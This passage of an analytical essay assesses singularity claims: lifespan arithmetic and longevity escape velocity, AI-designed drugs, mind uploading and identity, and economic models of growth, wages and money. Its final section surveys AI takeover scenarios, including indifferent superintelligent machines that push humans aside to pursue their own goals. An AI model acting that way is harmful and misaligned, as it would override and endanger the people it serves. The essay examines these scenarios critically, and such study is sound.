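His list of what this might achieve includes doubling the human lifespan to 150. He argues that this is "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. People who live to 150 might then reach escape velocity, though he says there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". At Davos in January 2025 he called the doubling "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

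### The arithmetic of living longer

An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If a treatment halved that risk at every age, a person of 78 would face the risk that a person of 70 faces now, and the average life would be about eight years longer. By the same reasoning, curing all cancer, which causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries, would add only a little over three years.

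Going from 75 to 150 in this way would take more than nine halvings, cutting the risk of death at every age to about one 660th of its present level. This makes Amodei's trend a weak guide. As he acknowledges, most of the twentieth century's gain came from preventing early deaths. A child who survives smallpox may gain seventy years, but an eighty-year-old who survives a heart attack usually gains only a few before something else kills them. Slowing ageing itself would do far more. A 30-year-old whose yearly risk of death is 0.07% can expect to live to about 79 if that risk doubles every eight years, but to about 114 if it doubles every sixteen.

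In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) worked out how fast death rates must fall to reach escape velocity. Ageing raises a person's risk of death every year, while medical progress lowers the risk at each age. If progress offsets ageing, the person's risk stays constant, and if it is faster, their remaining life expectancy grows as they get older. De Grey puts the threshold at a fall of about 10% a year. If the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, the threshold is 8.3%. The table applies the eight-year figure to a 60-year-old whose risk of dying this year is 1%, and assumes that death rates keep falling at the same pace forever.

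| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | What happens to this person's risk | Average years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 8 years | 22 |
| 2% | Doubles every 10 years | 26 |
| 5% | Doubles every 20 years | 36 |
| 8.3% | Stays at 1% | 100 |
| 10% | Halves every 37 years | No finite average, since 59% would never die |

The gains are modest until progress nears the threshold, and then they become enormous. This is why de Grey claimed that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. He also argued that nobody needs to cure ageing in one step, because a first treatment that added 30% to healthy life would give its users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop the next one.

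In the table's bottom row, deaths from every cause fall by 10% a year without end. Medicine alone could not achieve this, because some deaths have nothing to do with disease. If treatments removed ageing and left everyone with a yearly risk of death of 0.05%, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, people would live 2,000 years on average (1/0.0005). Half would die within about 1,400 years, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach 10,000.

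### Can medicine stop ageing?

To get from the core hypothesis to the end of ageing for people now alive, we need at least three bridging premises:

- Medicine can stop ageing in a living person.
- Researchers lack knowledge more than they lack time, data or trial results.
- The treatments reach people.

We also have to assume that the new minds work on ageing at all.

S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, is the best-known sceptic about the first of these. In 1990 he predicted that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to pass 85. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which he and his colleagues published in 2024, tests that prediction against death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries whose people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human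 Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years a decade for most of the twentieth century, but that since 1990 the gains had slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Of children born in Hong Kong in 2019, the researchers expect 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys to reach 100. They also calculated that if the old pace had continued, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120, a result they hoped readers would find absurd.

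The critics mostly accept the data. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* collects their replies. De Grey agrees that lifespans will rise by more than another decade only with fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but objects that the title of Olshansky's paper calls such breakthroughs implausible and that the paper gives no basis for this. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born, and says the paper "changes nothing" about the bet. Both men had agreed from the start that reaching 150 would take a breakthrough in the biology of ageing. In the paper, Olshansky and his colleagues likewise call radical life extension implausible unless new technologies address ageing itself.

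Other demographers disagree about the trend. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* supports Olshansky. For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year, and the forecast gains for later generations are 37% to 52% smaller. Even if death rates improved twice as much as expected, the old pace would not return, because medicine has already prevented most early deaths. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, published in January 2026, is more hopeful. Life expectancy is still rising in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland, and many experts also thought in the 1960s that progress was over, just before better treatment of heart disease led to further gains.

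Olshansky's data match what the arithmetic predicts for medicine that treats diseases one at a time. They are strong evidence against Amodei's extrapolation, but not much evidence about whether medicine can stop ageing, because nobody in the data had been treated for ageing. Animal experiments are the best evidence that it might. Amodei points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and to turtles that live for 200 years. Blagosklonny (2021) argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan and that nobody has yet properly tried such treatments on people.

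Even de Grey argues that treatments imitating a restricted diet extend life proportionally less in long-lived species, and that the gain in years may be about the same as in short-lived ones. If the rat drugs work like this, a drug that gives a rat another year might give a person little more than a year. He therefore puts his hopes in repairing the damage that ageing does. The turtles show that an animal can live a long time, but not that medicine can make a short-lived animal long-lived. The premise is plausible, and no law of physics is known to forbid it, but nobody has stopped ageing in any mammal.

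### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

Amodei takes this question more seriously than most optimists. He rejects the idea that superior minds would transform the world in seconds or days, because cells and animals run at a fixed speed, good data are scarce, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. For the same reasons, he doubts that a century of biology could fit into one year. But he argues that many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue hundreds at once, and that each needs only a few rounds of experiment.

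Drugs that AI helped to design are a first test. Canal 26's *La IA acelera la medicina* (September 2026) reported that China had conditionally approved mprosevir, a COVID-19 treatment. Its developers found more than a hundred promising molecules in a library of about 49 billion compounds. AI narrowed these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active. Improving the chosen molecule still took two years, and the project took three and a half years from the first candidate to the end of the clinical trials. That is fast for a drug, but COVID-19 trials are quick because patients recover or worsen within days.

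No AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which adds that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. Sources disagree on whether these drugs do better than others in trials. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, the first test of safety in people, but only 40% passed Phase II, the first real test of whether they work. The analysis found that the Phase II rate was no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives 45% for Phase II, against an industry average of 29%. The two AI figures are close, so the sources differ mostly on how often ordinary drugs pass, and both samples are small.

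Rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs, bears more directly on ageing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's target and its structure. The company later applied six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood, to samples from a 12-week trial with 42 patients. By these estimates, patients on the drug were about 2.6 to 6.2 years younger than those on a placebo, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging*. The effect was strongest around the fourth week. People don't become years younger in a month, so the clocks may be picking up something that changes quickly in sick people, such as inflammation. This doubt is a problem for Amodei, who thinks reliable measures of ageing might be the most important thing researchers need.

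Rentosertib's next trial began in September 2026 and will treat 320 patients for a year each. It should end in late 2029, and its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years in all "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026). A late-stage trial of a single drug could therefore take up much of Amodei's five to ten years.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect gets through much faster. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a thousand 70-year-olds whose yearly risk of death is 2% take a placebo, about 118 will die within five years. If another thousand take a drug that halves their risk, about 61 will die, a difference too large to be chance. But that drug adds only eight years to life. To find out whether a treatment lets people live to 150, researchers would have to wait until somebody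 was 150, or rely on an indirect measure. Amodei concedes in a footnote that we might double the human lifespan within his window without yet knowing it.

Kurzweil's digital trials would remove the wait, but they need a simulation of the whole human body that doctors can trust. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemical systems, said at a conference in Shanghai this year that there are good computer models for atoms and proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients". Superhuman minds might build such a simulation, but they would still need time to collect measurements of how real people age to check it against. The premise therefore looks about right for inventing treatments but wrong for proving that they stop ageing, so 2032 is very hard to defend.

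### Would the treatments reach people?

Amodei notes that people generally get to use drugs once they exist, unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight. But access to existing medicine is unequal. In 2014 the richest 1% of American men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%, and for women the gap was 10 years. Medicine accounts for only part of these gaps, since the rich also live in healthier conditions. De Grey worried that violence would follow if only some people could get rejuvenation treatments, as was then true of AIDS drugs. He hoped governments would pay for wider access once they saw that people who never grow frail need no pensions.

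This premise matters only to some versions of the claim. A single billionaire who stopped ageing would show that medicine can stop ageing, but the claim that people will stop dying of old age requires nearly everyone to get the treatment.

### Beating ageing without a singularity

De Grey's 2004 plan had no role for AI. He listed seven kinds of damage that build up in the body with age and proposed a therapy to repair each. He thought that human treatments were at least 25 years away and might take 100, but that with about $100 million a year, researchers could probably treble the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. No one had done this by the end of the decade, though he never got that much money. Biologists have made some progress by ordinary means. Silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm, and researchers have extended the lives of other animals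 by removing worn-out cells or by resetting cells to a younger state, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes.

A longer healthy life is independent of the core singularity hypothesis. Life expectancy rose for more than a century without superhuman intelligence, and it may continue to rise or stall whatever happens with AI.

The end of ageing is harder to classify because the answer depends on when it happens. If medicine can stop ageing and people are able to work out how, human scientists might do it in two or three centuries, and the consequence is independent. If it is impossible, no superintelligence will do it either. But Kurzweil claims it will happen soon enough for people now alive, and human researchers are very unlikely to be that quick. His claim is *conditional* because it needs much faster minds as well as the three premises above. Even this claim doesn't strictly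 need the whole hypothesis. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other shortages will soon limit progress. A single jump to very capable machines, followed by a plateau, would be enough for his forecast.

### Surviving as an upload

Uploading avoids the body's biological limits, but it would make someone immortal only if we could scan their brain in enough detail and run the result on a computer, the copy were conscious, and the copy were the same person.

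Researchers are very far from being able to scan and simulate a human brain. Biologists mapped the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly, or how the chemistry around them changes their behaviour. In 2024 scientists published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. The methods that reveal such detail require slicing up a dead brain.

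Nobody knows how detailed a simulation of a brain would have to be to upload a mind. In 2008 the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating how neurons fire would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, which the largest supercomputers can now do. Including the chemistry inside each cell would take about 10²⁵, and following single molecules would take about 10⁴³. Amodei thinks that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within the five to ten years his forecast covers.

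The best-known argument that the copy would be conscious is Chalmers's thought experiment about gradual replacement. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, and you behave the same throughout. If the final, all-silicon brain were not conscious, then either your experience vanished with the replacement of one particular neuron, or it faded away while you sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that you would stay conscious. The argument is persuasive if chips can do everything that matters about a neuron, but a critic would deny that they can. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) assumes that the human mind and body are computable, without arguing for it.

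The premise about identity is the hardest. Chalmers gave one argument on each side in his 2010 paper on the singularity. Suppose a machine scans your brain without harming it and starts up a copy. You are still sitting in the chair, so the copy is presumably someone else, and destroying your original brain during the scan could hardly turn the copy into you. Now suppose surgeons replace 1% of your brain each month for 100 months. You seem to survive each operation, so you survive them all and end up as an upload. If you can survive slow replacement, it is hard to see why fast replacement would kill you. Chalmers was inclined to think that he would survive gradual uploading, but was much less sure about the quick kind.

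Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that a copy can preserve what matters in survival. Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars. He then imagined a newer machine that leaves the original alive, but with a damaged heart that will fail within days. The dying traveller can talk to the replica, who will go home to the traveller's family and finish the traveller's book. Most people feel this would be little comfort, but Parfit thought it should be a great deal, because what matters is that somebody in the future continues your memories, character and plans. If two people did so, neither could be identical to you, since one person can't be two, but he thought this would be no worse than ordinary survival.

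If Parfit is right, the question of whether the upload is *really* you has no hidden answer that a superintelligence might discover. We could know everything about the brain and the copy and still have to decide how much the connection between them matters to us. If he is wrong, and there is a further fact about who survives, it is unclear how anyone could detect it, since the upload would sincerely say it was you either way.

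Kurzweil faces a version of this problem with his late father. He plans to have an AI use his father's records to build a program that talks and responds as his father would have. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a profile of Kurzweil unrelated to Amodei's essay of the same title, quotes him as conceding that, philosophically, this may not be his father. He then argues that the program would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive. Even if it were, that resemblance would not mean his father had survived. The program would also lack the brain scan that gives uploading its best claim to preserve a person, so even Parfit would probably think that much less of his father had been preserved.

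A person could survive by uploading only if their brain could be scanned and run, and if the upload were conscious and still the same person. Superhuman minds would make the scanning and running far easier and might make consciousness easier to understand, but they might not help settle whether the upload is the same person. Uploading could also come before a singularity, since Hutter lists uploading human minds and then improving them among the paths to one.

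### Never dying

Ending ageing would leave people with an average life of about 2,000 years, so anyone who wanted to live forever would also have to keep reducing the risk of dying from everything else. That risk doesn't have to reach zero. If it started at 0.05% a year and fell steadily, halving every century, a person would have a 93% chance of never dying, because their total risk over all time would be finite. But if the risk never fell below some minimum, however tiny, they would be certain to die eventually.

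Uploads could get much closer to immortality than bodies could, by keeping spare copies. If each of two copies has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the two risks are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is one in 10,000. With ten such copies, the chance of losing them all would be almost zero. In practice the risks are related, because a war, a shared software fault or an owner who stops paying for the electricity could destroy every copy. Vinge limited his promise of immortality to as long as we can make the universe last. Never dying would require the risks to keep shrinking forever, which physics may well rule out.

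Vinge thought that even a mind that escaped every accident would eventually either repeat itself like a tape loop or grow into someone else, a dilemma he described in 1993. He expected the repetition to begin after "a few thousand years", which is not much longer than people would live on average if they didn't age. In a 1995 Wired interview, *Singular Visionary*, he said that his dream was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever", but that defining this precisely might make it sound like many people's idea of hell. He thought human beings lacked the depth to make use of 10,000 years.

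The worry about repetition is weaker than it sounds. A brain has so many possible states that it could go on for far longer than the age of the universe without repeating one, and the world would keep supplying new things to think about. Vinge presumably meant that the new states would stop being different in interesting ways, just as a chess player's ten-millionth game might feel much like earlier ones. But many people enjoy the same music and company for decades, and a person who forgets as much as we do may never notice the repetition.

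Growth is the more serious difficulty. Vinge asked whether you would still be the same person if you became twice the person you are, or a million times as much. In 1993 he thought that the later mind would contain everything the original had been and vastly more, and compared the process to new life growing gradually out of old. This is Parfit's problem again, spread over time. Each year's mind would be closely connected to the last, but after enough years hardly any of the original's concerns might be left, and the connection would be more like that between a person and a remote ancestor. Someone who cares only that the chain continues could count this as living forever, but someone who wants to remain recognisably themselves could not. If Vinge is right about the tape loop, more intelligence would not help the second person, because it would change them.

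## Would a singularity end money and work?

People who expect a singularity to transform the economy often treat three predictions as one: output will grow much faster than ever before, people will stop working for pay, and money will disappear. Any one of these could happen without the others. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades while hundreds of millions of people moved into paid jobs. Pensioners have stopped working but still need money, and parents do a great deal of unpaid work.

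Elon Musk told The Economist in July that money "won't matter" by 2036, because robots and AI will produce more goods and services than people could consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In the same interview he said that the Treasury should send people cheques. The Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* that cheques are no use if money doesn't matter, and supposed that he wants them only for the transition. At the White House on 29 September, Musk again promised a "universal high income", but also said that "jobs have always changed" (Gulf News, *Elon Musk*).

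Altman used to favour a universal basic income. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him as now preferring "universal basic wealth", in which everyone owns a share of what AI produces. This assumes that money or something like it survives, since a share is worth having only if its owner can exchange the returns for something.

Clark's prediction concerns only growth. In his Bangkok lecture, he described an extreme scenario in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, 2026). That is roughly 9% a year for four years.

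The hope is older than computers. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off and would need to work only about 15 hours a week. He was right about growth. Jones (2026) shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American incomes have risen by about 2% a year since 1880, a rate that produces a nearly sevenfold rise between 1930 and 2026. But most full-time employees still work more than twice Keynes's 15 hours. He had seen one possible reason, that the desire to be ahead of other people might have no limit. He expected people to stop admiring the love of money, but he did not expect money itself to disappear.

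### How fast could the economy grow?

Clark's figure comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Anthropic's economists and their collaborators. It models three possible futures without assigning them probabilities. The table combines the results in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* with the unemployment rates in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

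| Scenario for 2030 | US output, 2025 prices | Compared with no AI | Unemployment | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | Little changed | 59.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 4.6% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | Nearly 12% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Anthropic thinks this would probably require self-improving AI that companies adopt quickly. Some economists who read a draft thought the scenario was better described as a thought experiment.

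Clark's lecture is about faster science, but nearly all the growth in this model comes from AI doing office work. Faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, because research still has to wait for physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues say that their model probably understates this effect, and that it cannot produce the runaway growth found in some other models. The $44 trillion is therefore an estimate of what very fast office automation would do, and we can learn little from it about a singularity.

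For that, we need to know what happens when some things become unlimited and others don't. Suppose that 80% of today's spending goes on things that machines will make in unlimited quantities, and 20% on things that nobody can make more of. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people switch between the two as relative prices change. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, as cars and roads are, and more of one is of limited use without the other. Korinek and colleagues assume a σ of 0.5 between tasks. With that value, output compared with today is

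*Y* = 1 / (0.8/*x* + 0.2/*z*)

where *x* is the quantity of the abundant things and *z* the quantity of the scarce ones, each compared with today. If *z* stays at 1 while *x* grows without limit, the first term in the brackets shrinks to nothing, and output approaches 1/0.2, or five times today's level.

| Abundant things | Total output | Share of spending on scarce things | Price of scarce things, compared with the average price |
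|---|---|---|---|
| Today's quantity | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 33% | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 71% | 13 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 96% | 23 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 100% | 25 |

Most of the gain in output comes early. Raising the abundant part of the economy from 10 to 100 times its present size adds only about a third to output, because people who already have plenty of machine-made goods compete for whatever is still scarce and bid up its price.

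This result depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.2, output could rise by only half, while at σ = 0.8 it could reach 625 times today's level. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and above 1 spending moves towards the abundant things instead. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. Economists draw those estimates from fairly small price changes, which may be a poor guide to what people would do if most goods became almost free.

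The scarce part might also shrink. With σ at 0.5, if machines become able to make half of what is now scarce, the ceiling rises from five times today's output to ten, and if only 1% stays scarce, it rises to a hundred. Jones reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model. Computers can invert matrices quickly, but someone must still decide which matrix to invert, so the large gains arrive only once machines take over the vast majority of such "weak links".

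Economists argued about this before the current AI boom. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) wrote that the key question is how well information can substitute for conventional inputs. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, he simulated an economy in which information capital improves by 10% a year and its elasticity of substitution with labour (σ) is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes, and capital takes a rising share of income. He then looked for such signs in real economies. If a singularity were close, productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was slowing down. The data contradicted four of his six predictions, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

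These tests can detect a singularity only after it has reached the whole economy, so a speed-up inside AI companies, such as the one METR measured at Anthropic, would not show up in them for some time. The tests are still useful as warning signs. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital's share of income rises from about 40% to 55% in four years, the kind of change Nordhaus was looking for.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of runaway growth. In the first, the growth rate keeps rising but output is finite at every date, which can happen if machines take over all production. In the second, output becomes infinite in finite time, which can happen if machines also take over all research. The second is the economic version of the case in the growth equation where λ exceeds β, and it fails to describe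 reality for the same reason. They also warned that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

Charles Jones now thinks growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" His evidence includes the history of computers, which are everywhere but still account for only a few per cent of American business income because their prices fell so fast. The abundant part behaves the same way in the bottleneck model. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the main simulation in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) has output only 4% higher by 2040.

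Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even Jones's fastest case, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. The blogger expects growth of at least 30%, because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Academic forecasts also differ widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which output grows by 18% a year. Much of this disagreement is about which tasks machines will be able to do and when, and economists have no special expertise on that question.

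If the core hypothesis is true, very fast growth would follow as long as people put the new minds to work throughout the economy and those minds can make or replace most of what is now scarce, including physical work. Both conditions seem fairly likely to be met over several decades, but much less likely within four years, because someone has to build the robots and power stations.

### Would people still work for pay?

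*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Restrepo, gives a clear account of what happens to wages after full automation. He assumes that every kind of valuable work, including work that needs robots or a sympathetic manner, can be done with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

Wages do not fall to zero in this world, because computing power always has other uses. If a computer can do an accountant's daily work for $60 worth of computing, an employer will pay a human accountant up to $60 for the day, but never more, however rich the economy becomes. Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck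 work, either alone or alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile. Output then grows with computing power while total wages level off, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

Total wages nevertheless end up no lower than before. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so an efficient economy must value their work at least that highly. This argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, the people in the zone might not be able to afford them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of both. His result also applies only to workers as a whole. In his model, a particular group's pay can drop overnight when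 a machine takes over the last task that only that group could do.

The fall in the workers' share might take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ calculations a second, and that one human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest estimate, eight billion brains perform 8,000 times as many calculations as all the computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain does, human work would stay valuable until computing had grown several thousandfold. But AI may well need far less, since a pocket calculator already does arithmetic much more efficiently than a brain.

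Restrepo also finds no growth explosion, even when machines do all the science. This is partly because he assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate. If a richer economy built data centres faster, growth could reinforce itself, as in the financial loop Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Others have changed his assumptions about work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if physical work is much harder to automate than mental work. In a worked example, workers' share of income stays near one half long after machines have taken over the mental tasks, and it never reaches zero if some physical work stays impossible to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking as the bottleneck, because people must verify machines' work before anyone can safely rely on it. This would keep some people in work, though perhaps only until machines become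 better at checking too.

Automation can raise wages when it leaves some tasks to people. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse, since a self-driving car does the whole job. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, workers' share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest, so more automation should raise pay even as workers' share falls. Below that level, further automation would lower pay.

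Growth alone would do little for people who live on their wages. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers receive about $20 trillion in 2030, almost exactly as much as they would without AI, and the owners of capital receive all of the extra $11 trillion or so. Compared with a world without AI, knowledge workers earn 11.5% less and other workers 34% more. Almost one knowledge worker in five is unemployed. Someone would have to redistribute the gains, through taxes, cheques or the shares that Altman wants. Vinod Khosla, an investor who shares much of Musk's optimism, wrote that money will stop mattering in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

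Most paid work could disappear without superintelligence, although a singularity would make that more likely and probably much faster. Restrepo's argument only requires machines that match people, and Vinge expected mass unemployment before the singularity. If machines reached roughly human ability at most jobs, became cheap, and then never improved again, the core hypothesis would be false, but most people would have lost their jobs.

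The end of *all* paid work is a stronger claim. Employers might stop wanting to pay anyone, or people might become rich enough not to want the pay. The first seems unlikely even with superintelligence, because customers sometimes want a human. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but sponsors still pay grandmasters, and hardly anyone watches two programs play each other. The second is Keynes's version. It depends on who receives the income from machines and whether people want to work anyway, and superhuman machine ability doesn't determine either.

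### What money does

Economists usually say money has three functions. It is a *means of exchange*, so a baker who wants a haircut does not have to find a barber who wants bread. It is a *unit of account*, which lets people compare the cost of different things. It is also a *store of value*, which lets people earn now and spend later.

Musk says that if output grows faster than the supply of money, prices will fall. This is broadly right, though the Mises Institute objects that prices also depend on how much cash people want to hold. Musk has also said that saving for the distant future is "pointless", according to IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'*. But if he is right about prices, a dollar saved today will buy more in 2036 than it does now.

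When a good is abundant enough, nobody can charge for it. Air is usually free, for example, although divers pay for it. Money would disappear only if nothing people trade were scarce, or if people had another way to share out scarce goods.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* reports that Musk told investors a superintelligence could build anyone a castle "as a side project". The stone and labour might be almost free, but the castle would still need land, and two people may want the same stretch of coast. Machines can build islands and make deserts pleasant to live in, but they can't make more land near a particular person's family. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek lists land, raw materials and perhaps energy as things that could gain value as machines and labour get cheaper.

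Energy may become very cheap for a time. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, but if energy use grew by 15% a year, it would reach that amount in about 65 years. Musk plans to put data centres in space, which would postpone the limit without removing it. The economy could also grow faster than its energy use, as rich countries' economies have done in recent decades.

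Computing power would probably be scarcer after a singularity, in the sense that people would have far more valuable uses for it. An hour that a superintelligence spends on a castle is an hour it does not spend on a cure for somebody's illness. Restrepo's theory of wages depends on this scarcity, since computing has a price in his model even when it can do everything.

Status goods are scarce by definition. There is only one original *Mona Lisa*, however many paintings a machine produces, and only a few people can sit in the front row. Human attention is also scarce. A machine may be a better teacher or listener, but anyone who wants an hour with a particular person must compete for that person's 24 hours a day. Keynes's second class of needs would therefore survive any amount of abundance. Status and attention, two of the five kinds of scarcity, hardly depend on technology, and in the bottleneck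 model people spend nearly all their income on whatever stays scarce.

### Could a superintelligence replace prices?

People share out some scarce things without money. Nearly every country bans the sale of kidneys, and doctors allocate donated ones by medical match, urgency and waiting time. The question is whether a superintelligence could allocate all scarce things without money.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan an economy rationally. If the state owns all the factories and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Planners then cannot tell whether a railway is worth the steel it uses, because they have no common measure for comparing it with the other things they could make from that steel. Friedrich Hayek added in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts a planner needs are scattered among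 millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without knowing that the mine closed.

The economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. That was far too optimistic, but a superintelligence with sensors in every warehouse might manage it. It is harder to answer Hayek's point that some of the facts don't exist until people have to choose. Someone who can have anything by asking has no reason to work out whether they would rather have a sea view or an extra bedroom, and has an incentive to exaggerate how much they want both. A superintelligence might predict our choices better than we can, but we would have to trust its predictions over what we say we want. The economy it had to plan would also be far more complicated than today's, because it would be full of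 other intelligent machines.

Even a perfect planner would need something like prices. To use steel well, it must know how much one more tonne would add in each possible use, and move steel between uses until no transfer would improve the result. The value of the last tonne then functions as a price. So the planner would still use a unit of account in its calculations, though nobody would need to carry cash.

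People would probably start trading again anyway. The economist R. A. Radford, a prisoner of war in the Second World War, described in 1945 how prisoners received nearly identical parcels of food and cigarettes and soon began trading the contents because their tastes differed. Cigarettes became their currency, and prices rose and fell with the cigarette supply. To keep money from reappearing, a planner would have to satisfy everyone so exactly that nobody wanted to trade, or forbid trading. There would also have to be only one planner, since several superintelligences with different owners would presumably need a way to trade with one another.

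A singularity would end money only under further conditions, which are unlikely to be met. Abundance alone wouldn't be enough, because original paintings and hours in the day would stay scarce however intelligent machines became. Planning might be enough, but only if people permanently handed nearly all decisions about scarce things to one system. A weaker version of Musk's claim is much more plausible. If a singularity makes food, clothes, medicine and entertainment almost free, most people may rarely think about what those things cost, and money may matter to them mainly when they compete for scarce things, such as houses on the same street.

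## Would a singularity bring machine domination?

People who fear that machines will take over may have any of three futures in mind:

- In an *uprising*, machines come to hate us or to want their freedom, and they rebel.
- In a *takeover by indifferent machines*, very capable systems pursue goals that have nothing to do with us. They push us aside because we are in the way or because we own something they can use.
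- In a *gradual handover*, nothing rebels and nothing seizes power. People pass one decision after another to machines that decide better or more cheaply, until they can no longer steer their own societies.

Films made a machine uprising the best-known version of machine domination, but hardly any serious writer defends the idea. Researchers debate whether machines might seize control and, more recently, whether people might hand it to them.

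### Indifference and Good's condition

Indifferent machines could do as much damage as hostile ones. Eden points out that farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and that hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. He expects superintelligent beings to care less about us as the gap in intelligence grows. They might destroy a city with as little hesitation as we destroy an anthill in the path of a new motorway.

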